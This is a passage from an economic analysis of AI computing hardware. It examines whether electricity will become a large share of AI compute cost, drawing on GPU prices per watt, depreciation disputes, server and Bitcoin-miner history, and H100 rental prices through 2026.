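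Six-year-old A100s are still in use, which suggests that replacement is harder than the calculation assumes. New GPUs may be unavailable, and an old air-cooled building may be unable to power or cool a modern rack. CoreWeave's loan agreements also restrict sales of its GPU servers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The A100 also earns more per kilowatt than the H100. Zeoli's estimate of 5 cents an hour for electricity implies that an A100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so a rent of $1.30 an hour comes to $1.86 per kilowatt. An H100 at $2.40 an hour earns $1.71 per kilowatt, so replacing A100s with H100s wouldn't increase the rent earned from the same power.

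A company can also keep old chips and run them at lower power. *The Joule Point* (2026) found that running GPUs at their most efficient power setting used a quarter to a third less energy for the same work. The company could use the saving to run more chips under a fixed power limit.

A power shortage may even extend the lives of old chips if their owner cannot easily replace them. The shortage delays new data centers, so customers pay more for machines that already have power. Tom's Hardware gives power constraints as one reason CoreWeave's older GPUs are still profitable. Shortages therefore shorten the lives of inefficient chips only where the owner can install new ones on the same connection.

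The incentive to replace chips early also weakens as progress slows. If efficiency improved by only 10% a year, it would take about 17 years, instead of 5, for new chips to become five times as efficient as old ones. If efficiency stopped improving, replacing a working chip would free no power. A power shortage can therefore hold down energy's share of cost while chips are improving quickly, but it would have much less effect in the long slowdown that Cannell had in mind.

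## How falling chip prices change energy's share of cost

Cannell also argued that cheaper chip production could raise energy's share of cost. If a factory could make the same GPU for half the money, the buyer would pay much less for hardware but the same for electricity. But new GPUs are usually more efficient as well as cheaper per calculation, so the electricity bill for a given amount of work falls too. Energy's share rises only if the hardware bill falls faster.

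### Dollars of hardware per watt

The comparison comes down to how many dollars of hardware a buyer pays for each watt it draws:

Dollars per watt = energy efficiency ÷ price-performance

Dividing a chip's energy efficiency (FLOP per second per watt) by its price-performance (FLOP per second per dollar) gives its price in dollars per watt. An H100 that costs $26,000 and draws 700 watts costs about $37 per watt. If price-performance grows at a rate a and efficiency at a rate b, dollars per watt grow at about b − a. Energy's share of cost therefore rises when a is larger than b, provided that the electricity price and the rate of obsolescence stay the same.

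Suppose the H100's successor is twice as fast at the same price. If it draws 700 watts, as the H100 does, price-performance and energy efficiency both double, and the buyer still pays $37 per watt. If it draws 1,400 watts, only price-performance doubles. The buyer then pays $18.50 per watt, and energy's share of cost nearly doubles.

### Which rate is faster

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Performance per watt has improved by about 40% a year. Dividing 1.40 by 1.49 gives 0.94, so chip cost per watt has been falling by about 6% a year and energy's share of total cost has been rising slowly. At that pace, a share of 5% would take 11 years to reach 9.5% and 47 years to reach half.

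Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the improvement in price-performance runs from 36% to 66% a year, so the price of chips per watt could be rising by 3% a year or falling by 16%. The price-performance and efficiency trends also cover different chips, because the first averages everything that companies bought and the second follows the leading chips.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes watts per dollar as roughly flat. It reports that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 32% a year. Its two figures for growth in energy efficiency don't match. One is 40% a year, and the other is a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Watts per dollar would have fallen over the long run with the first figure and risen slightly with the second, so "roughly flat" is a fair summary.

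Price per watt changed more for individual chips than for the averages. NVIDIA's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and drew 300 watts, or $19 per watt. The H100 launched six years later at $34,000, or $49 per watt. Energy therefore became a smaller part of the cost of a flagship GPU over that period, whereas Cannell expected its share to grow in the long run.

Some forecasters expected a reversal. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects costs and power needs that imply the cost per watt falls by about 8% a year, to $27 in 2027.

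### A bet on price-performance

In 2023 Cannell argued on LessWrong that Moore's Law was ending, citing the manufacturing plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, thought computation per dollar mattered more for forecasting AI. He predicted it would keep doubling every two to three years, and offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that over the next six years it would double faster than once every three years.

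Cannell said he might accept, but first wanted to agree on what counted as a FLOP, which GPUs qualified and how to measure prices. He preferred a standard rental price that included power. He also pointed out that his claim had been about transistor density. Designers could still get more calculations from the same number of transistors, so he expected performance per dollar to improve somewhat even after Moore's Law ended.

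They never made the bet. Cannell later said he probably should have taken a narrow version of it, because the H100 cost more than the A100 roughly in proportion to its extra speed. Epoch AI's figures mostly support his claim about price. In early 2023 the H100 delivered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, and average performance per dollar across all purchases grew by 6% a year until mid-2024. Then companies switched to Blackwell, and the average roughly doubled in a year.

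By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance as in early 2023. Habryka needed a 1.9-fold gain by then and a fourfold gain by 2029, so he would have been comfortably ahead.

Rubin may slow the trend. Morgan Stanley estimates that a 72-GPU Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Rubin performs about 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per second, so a dollar spent on complete racks buys only about 20% more computing power. Cannell's preferred measure would also have supported his argument recently, since the price of one-year H100 rentals rose by more than a third in the year to May 2026.

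### From the A100 to Rubin

The table gives the price of the GPU alone. Except for Rubin, each price is the geometric midpoint of a range from Epoch AI, which combines NVIDIA's revenue with press reports and analysts' estimates.

| GPU | Price | Range | Rated power | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020), at 2022–23 prices | $12,200 | $10,000–15,000 | 400 W | 31 |
| H100 (2022), at 2023 prices | $30,700 | $27,000–35,000 | 700 W | 44 |
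| H100, at 2025 prices | $25,600 | $22,000–30,000 | 700 W | 37 |
| GB200 (2024) | $37,200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1,200 W | 31 |
| GB300 (2025) | $43,200 | $38,000–49,000 | 1,400 W | 31 |
| Rubin (2026) | $55,000 | One bank's estimate | 2,300 W | 24 |

The H100 price is the best documented. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million GPUs of that generation, or $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI estimated the GB300's price by adding 10 to 20% to the GB200's. The $55,000 price for Rubin is Morgan Stanley's forecast of what the largest buyers will pay.

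A rough total for the whole market gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to about $355 billion of spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It estimates that all the chips sold by then would need 30 gigawatts, which is 2.5 times the chips' own draw, to allow for other equipment and cooling. The chips alone would draw 12 gigawatts, so the spending comes to about $30 per watt of chip power.

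Rubin's apparent drop to $24 per watt is uncertain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports that the same Morgan Stanley estimate puts the GPUs in a GB300 rack at about $2.5 million. That is $35,000 each, or $25 per watt, so by the bank's figures the cost per watt barely changed between the two generations. Rubin's figure also depends on the power setting, and would be $31 per watt at the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA first announced.

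A chip maker can therefore lower dollars per watt by running the chip harder, and a shortage of chips gives it a reason to. Patel said that AI chips use roughly one watt per square millimeter, and that doubling this might yield only 20% more performance, which he considered a huge win when factories can't make enough chips. Doubling the power would also cut performance per watt by 40% and halve the dollars per watt, so the shortage would raise energy's share of cost without chips becoming cheaper.

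Buyers need complete servers, and server prices give a different result. The next table estimates energy's share of cost for a new machine, with electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and a yearly hardware cost of 45% of the purchase price (10% interest, 5% breakdown and 30% obsolescence, as before). It assumes that the extra energy used by cooling and electrical losses offsets the energy saved when the machine runs below full power. It leaves out buildings, staff and outside networking; including them would lower energy's share.

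| System | Price | Other estimates | Power | Dollars per watt | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | $199,000 | List price, before discounts | 6.5 kW | 31 | 4% |
| H100 server, 2023 | $270,000 | $280,000 for a Chinese version | 10.2 kW | 26 | 5% |
| H100 server, 2025 | $190,000 | About $280,000 in public listings | 10.2 kW | 19 | 7% |
| GB200 rack | $3.1 million | $2.6–3.5 million | 125 kW | 25 | 5% |
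| GB300 rack | $4 million | $3–6.5 million | 136 kW | 29 | 4% |
| Rubin rack | $7.8 million | $5–9.1 million | 230 kW | 34 | 4% |

Energy's share of cost is between about 3% and 7% at every price in the table. The $190,000 server and the $3.1 million rack are Patel and Nishball's figures for large cloud companies. Epoch AI collected the older server prices and the GB200 range. The highest GB300 price and the lowest Rubin price come from an industry source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. That source's Rubin and GB300 quotes overlap, which shows how much prices depend on the configuration and the seller.

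At the central prices, complete systems have become more expensive per watt since the H100's price fell, even though GPUs have not. GPUs made up more than 60% of the price of a GB300 rack but only about half the price of a Rubin rack, and memory now accounts for a quarter. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment bank Bernstein's $9.1 million estimate for a Rubin rack assumes high-bandwidth memory will cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin GPU would cost about $15,000.

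### NVIDIA's margin and custom chips

Much of what buyers pay for a GPU is gross profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to produce, or $5 per watt. Buyers pay around six times that. NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 75% across its GPUs, though some of it covers research and design. This margin raises the cost of a GPU-hour without adding to the electricity bill, which keeps energy's share of the cost low.

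Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips, though Google still pays a margin to Broadcom, which arranges production and keeps perhaps 60% of the price. Google's TPU v6e costs it only about $4,100, and Amazon's Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. According to Epoch AI, the TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. A chip as energy-efficient as the H100 with 4.4 times its price-performance would cost $8 per watt instead of $37.

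Patel was referring to this when he said energy might become 30% of a cluster's cost. He expected it only after chip supply caught up with demand, perhaps around 2035, if companies moved to custom chips and NVIDIA's margins fell below 70%.

We can test this with the earlier breakdown of an H100-hour, which came to $1.37. GPUs made up 72% of the price of an H100 server in 2023, so they account for about 39 of the 54 cents that the server adds to the hourly cost. Cheaper GPUs also reduce the interest. The last column assumes that a cluster's GPUs run near full power all year, which would take 14 cents of electricity per H100-hour.

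| Change | Total with 10 cents of electricity | Energy share | Share with 14 cents of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.37 | 7% | 10% |
| NVIDIA's margin falls from 75% to 50% | $1.11 | 9% | 12% |
| GPUs sell at production cost | $0.98 | 10% | 14% |
| All computing equipment costs a fifth as much | $0.51 | 20% | 26% |
| All computing equipment is free | $0.29 | 34% | 42% |

Removing NVIDIA's entire margin on the GPUs raises energy's share by only three or four percentage points, because the owner still pays for processors, memory, networking, spare parts, a building and staff. Energy's share would reach 30% only if nearly everything in the racks became several times cheaper.

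Patel's 30% is easier to reach if energy includes the building and its power equipment, which would bring the share to 23% with GPUs priced at production cost. He also started from 10 to 15%, so his figure requires a smaller increase. As a forecast for electricity alone, 30% looks too high unless power becomes more expensive or profits fall across the whole supply chain.

Custom chips are spreading quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But only companies that use their own designs get the low prices. An AI developer that rents TPUs also pays for Google's profit, so electricity is a smaller share of its compute cost.

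### If chip factories became much cheaper

Cannell's second route would matter far more if AI and robots made chip factories much cheaper to build and run while energy efficiency stalled. Nobody knows whether either will happen, so this argument is conditional. The table starts from the H100 in the previous section, with an installed price of $35,000 and a yearly electricity bill of $860, and lowers only the price.

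| Installed price per GPU | Energy share at 30% obsolescence | Energy share with no obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 5% | 14% |
| $7,000 | 21% | 45% |
| $3,500 | 35% | 62% |
| $350 | 85% | 94% |

A tenfold fall in chip prices would make electricity the largest cost once prices settled. The effect would be weaker while prices were still falling, because each new batch of cheap chips would reduce the value of the old ones. If prices were halving every year, chips would lose about 50% of their value annually to obsolescence, and energy's share of cost at a chip price of $3,500 would be 27%.

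Cheaper factories would not necessarily make GPUs cheaper. If a B200 cost nothing to make and NVIDIA kept the same profit in dollars, the GPU's price would fall by only about 17%. Competition would have to force sellers to pass the savings on to buyers. Buildings and staff would also need to get cheaper, because at their present cost of 19 cents per GPU-hour, energy's share would be only 33% even with a $350 GPU and no obsolescence.

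If chips were very cheap, owners could also buy more of them and run them more slowly at a lower voltage. If two half-speed chips together used 64% as much electricity as one at full speed, as in the earlier example, the second chip would pay for itself once the installed price per chip fell below about $2,100, assuming the chips don't become obsolete. Efficiency would improve without better chip designs, and at an installed price of $350 per chip, energy would make up 84% of the total cost instead of 94%.

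The more serious problem with Cannell's conclusion is that it requires chips to get cheaper faster than electricity. Robots able to build cheap chip factories could probably build cheap power plants too, and solar panels and batteries are also made in factories. If chips and electricity both became ten times cheaper, energy's share of cost would not change. Chips could still get cheaper faster than electricity if land, fuel or permits kept power expensive after automation had cut manufacturing costs.

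In a 2023 exchange with Cannell, Habryka argued that the Earth has so much unused energy and material that AI would have little need for denser transistors in the near future. Cannell replied that past gains in computation per dollar had come from shrinking transistors, and that growing by building more factories would be very slow. If Cannell is right, chips cheap enough to make electricity the main cost would probably arrive well after the first human-level AI.

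## Whether computing hardware has held its value longer

Cannell's depreciation argument is a forecast for AI chips, but owners of other computers have already dealt with slower chip progress and large electricity bills. Two decades ago, engineers expected the electricity used to run ordinary servers to cost more than the servers themselves. In Bitcoin mining, electricity is the largest cost. AI chips have held their value better than many investors expected, possibly because chips are scarce rather than because progress has slowed.

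### The server forecasts of 2005 to 2009

In 2005 Luiz Barroso, a Google engineer, warned in the magazine ACM Queue that electricity could soon cost more than the servers it powered. He took a $3,000 server that drew 200 watts on average and doubled the power to allow for cooling and electrical losses. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity came to about $1,260, or 42% of the server's price. Google's servers had been getting faster without doing more work per watt. If speed and power both kept growing by 20% a year, a server bought five years later would use about $3,140 of electricity over its life, more than the machine cost.

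In 2007, Christian Belady, then at Hewlett-Packard, estimated that the power and cooling equipment for a basic server had cost as much as the server itself since 2004, and that electricity alone would cost as much by 2008.

James Hamilton, who worked on data centers at Microsoft and then Amazon, disagreed. He spread the cost of buildings and equipment over their useful lives, and a building lasts much longer than a server. In his 2010 breakdown of a large data center, servers made up 57% of the monthly cost, power and cooling equipment 18%, electricity 13%, networking 8% and the rest of the building 4%. Electricity and the equipment for power and cooling therefore came to only 31% together. Their share would have been higher at a small corporate data center, because Hamilton was describing a large, efficient site with cheap power.

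Barroso's forecast depended on efficiency staying flat, but it rose. Bashroush (2020), in *Optimizing server refresh cycles with an aging Moore’s law*, tracked the performance per watt of hundreds of servers using public benchmark results. Replacing a server from 2008 or 2009 with a 2012 model might have given 200 to 300% more performance for the same power, a gain of roughly 40% a year. Barroso had written his article to argue for chips with several cores, which helped produce that gain.

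Electricity never cost large operators more than the machines did. In Patel and Nishball's 2023 breakdown, hosting, which includes the building as well as the power, was 42% of the cost of an ordinary server.

### Why companies kept servers longer

CPU progress then slowed, which makes servers a fair test of Cannell's reasoning. Bashroush found that replacing a 2015 server in 2019 might give only 20% more performance per watt, or about 5% a year. Newer servers also drew more power when idle, and servers were idle about three-quarters of the time. An owner might therefore save no electricity by replacing a three-year-old machine, although replacing a much older one was still worthwhile.

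Owners did wait longer to replace servers. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, the data center advisory group that published Bashroush's analysis, the usual time between replacements rose from about three years in 2015 to about five in 2020. The largest cloud companies also lengthened the useful life they assume for servers in their accounts, which spreads the price over more years and lowers the expense in each. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all used three years in 2019. Microsoft and Alphabet moved to four and then six years by 2023, and Amazon reached six in 2024. Meta went from four years to five during 2022.

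Slower CPU progress was probably one of several reasons the companies extended server lives. They mostly credited better software and maintenance. They also had a motive to assume longer lives, because lower depreciation raises reported profit. Alphabet expected the longer lives it adopted in 2023 to cut that year's depreciation by about $3.4 billion. The companies also kept extending server lives after AMD released much more efficient processors in 2019, which made slow progress a weaker reason to delay replacing servers.

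If the servers in Hamilton's breakdown lasted six years instead of three, their monthly cost would halve, ignoring interest. Electricity would then rise from 13% of the total to 18%, and all hosting costs together would rise from 35% to 49%. The 42% that Patel and Nishball found in 2023 is between 35% and 49%. We would expect such a rise if Cannell is right, but the two breakdowns cover different machines and kinds of data center, so other differences could explain it.

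Amazon moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, cutting the estimated life of some servers and networking equipment from six years back to five and citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The same month, Meta, which buys similar equipment, lengthened its own estimate to five and a half years.

### Bitcoin miners

A Bitcoin mining machine repeats one short calculation, called a hash, trillions of times a second. The first miner to find a result that meets the network's rules receives newly issued coins. Miners measure efficiency in joules per trillion hashes. The table uses specifications from Bitmain, the largest maker of these machines.

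| Machine | Year | Joules per trillion hashes | Efficiency gain per year since previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S1 | 2013 | 2,000 | |
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 98 | 170% |
| Antminer S19 Pro | 2020 | 29.5 | 35% |
| Antminer S21 XP | 2024 | 13.5 | 22% |

The early gains were so large because mining chips started on old manufacturing processes and quickly caught up with the rest of the industry. After that, they improved at about the same rate as GPUs.

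Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, according to a 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. That figure leaves out the price of the machines, so it isn't comparable with the energy shares for GPUs. A rough calculation can include that price. An Antminer S21 draws 3.5 kilowatts and sold for very roughly $3,500 in 2024. If its owner loses 45% of the price each year to interest, breakdown and obsolescence, as in the GPU calculations, the machine costs $1,575 a year. Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $1,533, which is 49% of the total. At 7 cents, electricity's share is 58%.

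Energy is such a large share of the miner's total cost because the machine costs only about $1 per watt, compared with $19 to $34 for complete GPU systems. It is cheap because it needs almost no memory or networking and its chip is simple. Bitcoin mining is therefore an example of Cannell's second route, in which hardware becomes so cheap that energy is the main cost. It is poor evidence for the first route, since electricity was the main cost of mining even when the machines were improving fastest.

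A high energy share also shortens a machine's life. If electricity costs half of the initial revenue, the retirement rule gives a life of 0.69/g years, or 2.3 years when revenue falls at 30% a year. At the same rate, a GPU whose electricity costs 7% of its rent would last about nine years. Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll estimated in 2021 that Bitcoin mining machines stayed profitable for 1.29 years on average. Some lasted much longer, and owners switched old S9s back on in 2021 when the price of Bitcoin rose sharply and made even inefficient machines profitable.

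Bitcoin's fixed output makes old machines lose revenue especially fast. The network issues a set number of coins about every ten minutes, and adjusts the mining difficulty every two weeks to keep that pace. The number is currently 3.125 and halves every four years. If every miner doubles its computing speed, each earns the same number of coins as before, so a new machine can only take coins from existing ones. Unless the coin's price rises enough to compensate, competition drives revenue down until the least efficient machines can't cover their electricity costs.

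Unlike more mining machines, more GPUs can produce more of something people want. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI use surged as the price of tokens, the units of text that models process, fell. An old GPU can keep earning money even as new ones are added. But Phillips also reports that growth in AI spending has slowed sharply. If that spending stopped growing, extra compute would only divide the same revenue among more chips, and GPU owners would be in much the same position as miners. Energy would still be a smaller share of their costs than it is for miners, as long as GPUs cost twenty or thirty times as much per watt as mining machines.

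### H100 rental prices since 2023

The best price series for AI chips comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. The table uses the range of one-year contract prices for the middle half of the market, from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The last column assumes electricity costs ten cents an hour.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint | Electricity as a share of the price |
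|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | 3% |
| Early 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | 4% |
| Early 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | 5% |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | 6% |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | 6% |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | 4% |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | 4% |

Until October 2025, the H100 lost value much as expected for an aging chip. Its rental price fell by about 21% a year, partly because better GPUs arrived and partly because the first shortage of H100s eased. The rental price then rose by 38% in five months.

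SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to a surge in demand, especially from AI agents that work through long tasks. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as companies installed Blackwell GPUs, which compute more cheaply. By March it was nearly impossible to rent H100s for any length of time. Customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some sublet spare capacity. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such deals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market, but other companies' figures also show a rise.

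The measured change in H100 prices depends heavily on the index. SemiAnalysis also publishes a broader index, which gives most weight to large cloud companies. It stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026 while contract prices jumped. Sellers of hourly rentals often leave their list prices unchanged for months, so in a shortage they sell out before they raise prices.

Prices later in 2026 come from other indexes and are not directly comparable with the table. Ornn, which runs a market for compute, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The rental company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October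 completed rentals averaged $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. By late November, an implied rental price for the H100 was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At any of these prices, electricity is 2 to 4% of what the customer pays.

### Burry's case for a short life

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits. The companies spread the price of AI equipment over five or six years, although NVIDIA releases much better chips every two or three. Burry estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

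Patel explained how Burry could be right. Every two years, NVIDIA triples or quadruples a GPU's performance while raising the price by 50 to 100%. If companies could buy as many new GPUs as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 once Blackwell was plentiful in 2026, and 70 cents once Rubin was plentiful in 2027. Over five years, the rent would average well below the $1.40 an hour it costs to own the chip.

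The chip would still be worth running at a rent of 70 cents an hour, because electricity, spare parts, the building and staff cost about 43 cents an hour in the earlier breakdown. Burry's argument therefore holds if GPUs lose most of their earning power within three years and owners can't recover what they paid, even if companies keep using them after that.

Patel knew of AI labs that had signed two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour in 2026, when many of the chips were already two years old. At $2.40, an owner with running costs of 43 cents an hour has nearly $2 left to pay for the equipment and interest. Patel said that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, because newer AI models get more and better work out of it. The chip may be more useful, but its rent has fallen from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023.

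How long a chip lasts only modestly changes energy's share of the cost. In the $1.37 breakdown, the server and other equipment cost 71 cents an hour over five years. Spreading that cost over three years raises the total to about $1.84 and cuts electricity's share from 7% to 5%. Spreading it over six years lowers the total to $1.25 and raises electricity's share to 8%. Both calculations keep interest the same. For Cannell's argument to hold, chips would have to last much longer than the lifespans in the accounting dispute.

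### What long contracts and used chips suggest

Buyers and sellers don't seem to expect today's rents to last. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares its analysts' estimates of prices for one-month and five-year rentals. The last column gives the price these estimates imply for the fourth and fifth years alone.

| GPU | Five-year price as share of one-month price | Implied price in years four and five |
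|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% |

If the H100's price is at 47% of its starting level after about four years, it has declined by 17% a year. The B200's price declines by 25% a year. Customers get a discount for committing to a long contract, so the expected fall in rents is probably smaller than these rates. Still, the figures look more like ordinary obsolescence after a temporary shortage than a lasting slowdown.

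The gap between short and long contracts is even larger for whole data centers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt-year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts from several companies paid $9.7 to $18.7 million. Building the capacity costs $8.6 to $11.4 million a year, spread over five years. The cheapest long contracts are therefore priced close to the cost of construction, while the short ones include a large premium for immediate access. A megawatt-year of electricity costs about $0.6 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is under 2% of the short-term price and up to 6% of the long-term price.

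The A100 offers the strongest evidence for a long useful life. A five-year contract signed in September 2026 would end when the chip was more than eleven years old, yet Ornn values that contract at 80% of the monthly rate. For one model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, Ornn calculated that A100s produced a million tokens for $0.12 and H100s for $0.27, because the A100 is much cheaper to rent. For a model that uses its whole network, the H100 was slightly cheaper. The comparison combines tests by different groups, and Ornn sells GPU price data, but it illustrates why a chip can remain useful after newer ones outperform it.

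Resale prices are less encouraging for owners. The *DumpsterCluster* paper found that by March 2026 a used A100 had lost 84% of its launch price, or about 27% a year. If the original price was near the $12,200 that Epoch AI estimates for 2022 and 2023, a used chip would cost about $2,000. Rented out at $1.30 an hour, with Zeoli's running cost of 40 cents an hour, it would earn back that price in about three months. Such a bargain couldn't last if buyers could easily put loose chips to work, but they also need a compatible server, a network and a powered building. The resale price of a bare chip therefore probably understates the value of one already in service.

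### Scarcity and slow progress

An old chip can stay valuable because progress is slow or because chips are scarce. Slow progress lowers rents, which raises energy's share of them, while scarcity raises rents and lowers energy's share. An H100 that uses ten cents of electricity an hour spends 7% of its $1.40 hourly ownership cost on energy, but only 4% of a $2.40 hourly rent.

The table compares what an H100 might have rented for in 2026 under different conditions. The figure for stopped progress comes from the earlier yearly cost calculation, which leaves out about 20 cents an hour for the building and staff.

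| Conditions in 2026 | H100 rent per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving and are plentiful (Patel's projection) | $1.00 | 10% |
| Chips have stopped improving and are plentiful | $0.70 | 14% |
| Chips keep improving and are scarce (actual contracts) | $2.40 | 4% |

Scarcity explains the actual rent far better than slower progress does. Slower progress could explain rents falling more slowly than before, but not a 38% rise in five months. Progress also hadn't obviously stalled, given Blackwell's large gain in performance per dollar.

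Relative prices support the same conclusion. 정 reports that in September 2026 the H100 rented for about half as much as the B200. By NVIDIA's ratings, the H100 performs about 44% as many 16-bit operations per second, so customers were paying roughly the same for each calculation on either chip. The H100 had lost value relative to the newer B200, but the price of all computing had risen enough to hide that decline.

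Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows a wider split among advertised prices. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. If slow progress were keeping up the value of old chips, the gap between old and new should have stayed small. The chips on offer changed over the two years, which accounts for some of the rise for the newest group but casts less doubt on the fall for the oldest.

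Demand for A100s grew faster than supply between March and September 2026. Ornn reports that customers were renting 74% of the available A100s in March and 90% in September, although the number on offer had grown by 13%. Hourly rents rose by 20% over the same months.

New servers also became more expensive, which made old ones worth more. In early 2026, contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four or five times their level of a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis, and server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some companies delayed or canceled purchases, which left fewer GPUs to rent. Measured by server prices, price-performance did improve more slowly, but the cause was a memory shortage, which raised the cost of hardware relative to electricity. For Cannell to be right, old chips had to hold their value while the total cost of computing fell.

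### Signs of a surplus in late 2026

The shortage may already be easing. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of GPU capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly looking for others to take over servers they had rented. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11 (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

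In the last full week of November, the price of renting a B300 fell by 5.7%, but the price rose by 4.7% for the B200 and 14.7% for the H200, according to figures EconoTimes published. Even after its price cut, SpaceX was charging several times what it costs to own a Blackwell GPU.

A surplus of chips would make the evidence on depreciation easier to interpret, because rents would move closer to cost. If the H100's rent fell to the $1 that Patel projected for a market with plenty of new chips, electricity's share of the rent would rise from 4% to 10%. Cannell predicted such an increase, but this one would come from the end of the shortage, while chips were still improving quickly. His explanation would fit only if H100s then kept most of their lower rent for years because new GPUs offered little more computing for the money.

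## Whether electricity supply limits the growth of AI compute

The GPU shortage of early 2026 could have come from too few chips or too little power to run them. Rental prices don't show which, because they cover both the chip and its power, so a shortage of either would raise them. To find out, we have to compare how fast the world can add power for AI with how fast it can add chips.

### How much power AI uses

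Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 gigawatts of power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The estimate is based on sales, so it counts chips in warehouses as well as chips in use, and it doesn't show whether the chips' owners have the power to run them.

The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this use grew 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that data centers use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity but finds that they are concentrated in a few places, where they can strain the local grid.

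In its spring 2026 update, the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. In November, its *World Energy Outlook* projected 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 gigawatts, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase in data centers' electricity use, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

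AI capacity grew quickly in 2026. In March, Patel expected companies to add roughly 20 gigawatts of server capacity that year in the United States alone. Cooling and electrical losses would bring that to about 25 gigawatts, nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's July guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says data center power needs are roughly doubling every year.

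Individual sites are growing slightly faster. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the largest in Epoch AI's database in May 2026 was New Carlisle, a 1.1-gigawatt site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by computing capacity.

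### From compute growth to power growth

More efficient chips supply part of the growth in compute, and extra power has to supply the rest:

Power growth = compute growth ÷ efficiency growth

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Its power has grown 2.3-fold a year, so computation per watt at these sites has improved by about 43% a year (3.3/2.3 ≈ 1.43), close to the 40% trend for leading chips. If efficiency stopped improving, as Cannell expects it eventually will for GPUs, power would have to grow 3.3-fold a year for compute to keep growing at the same rate.

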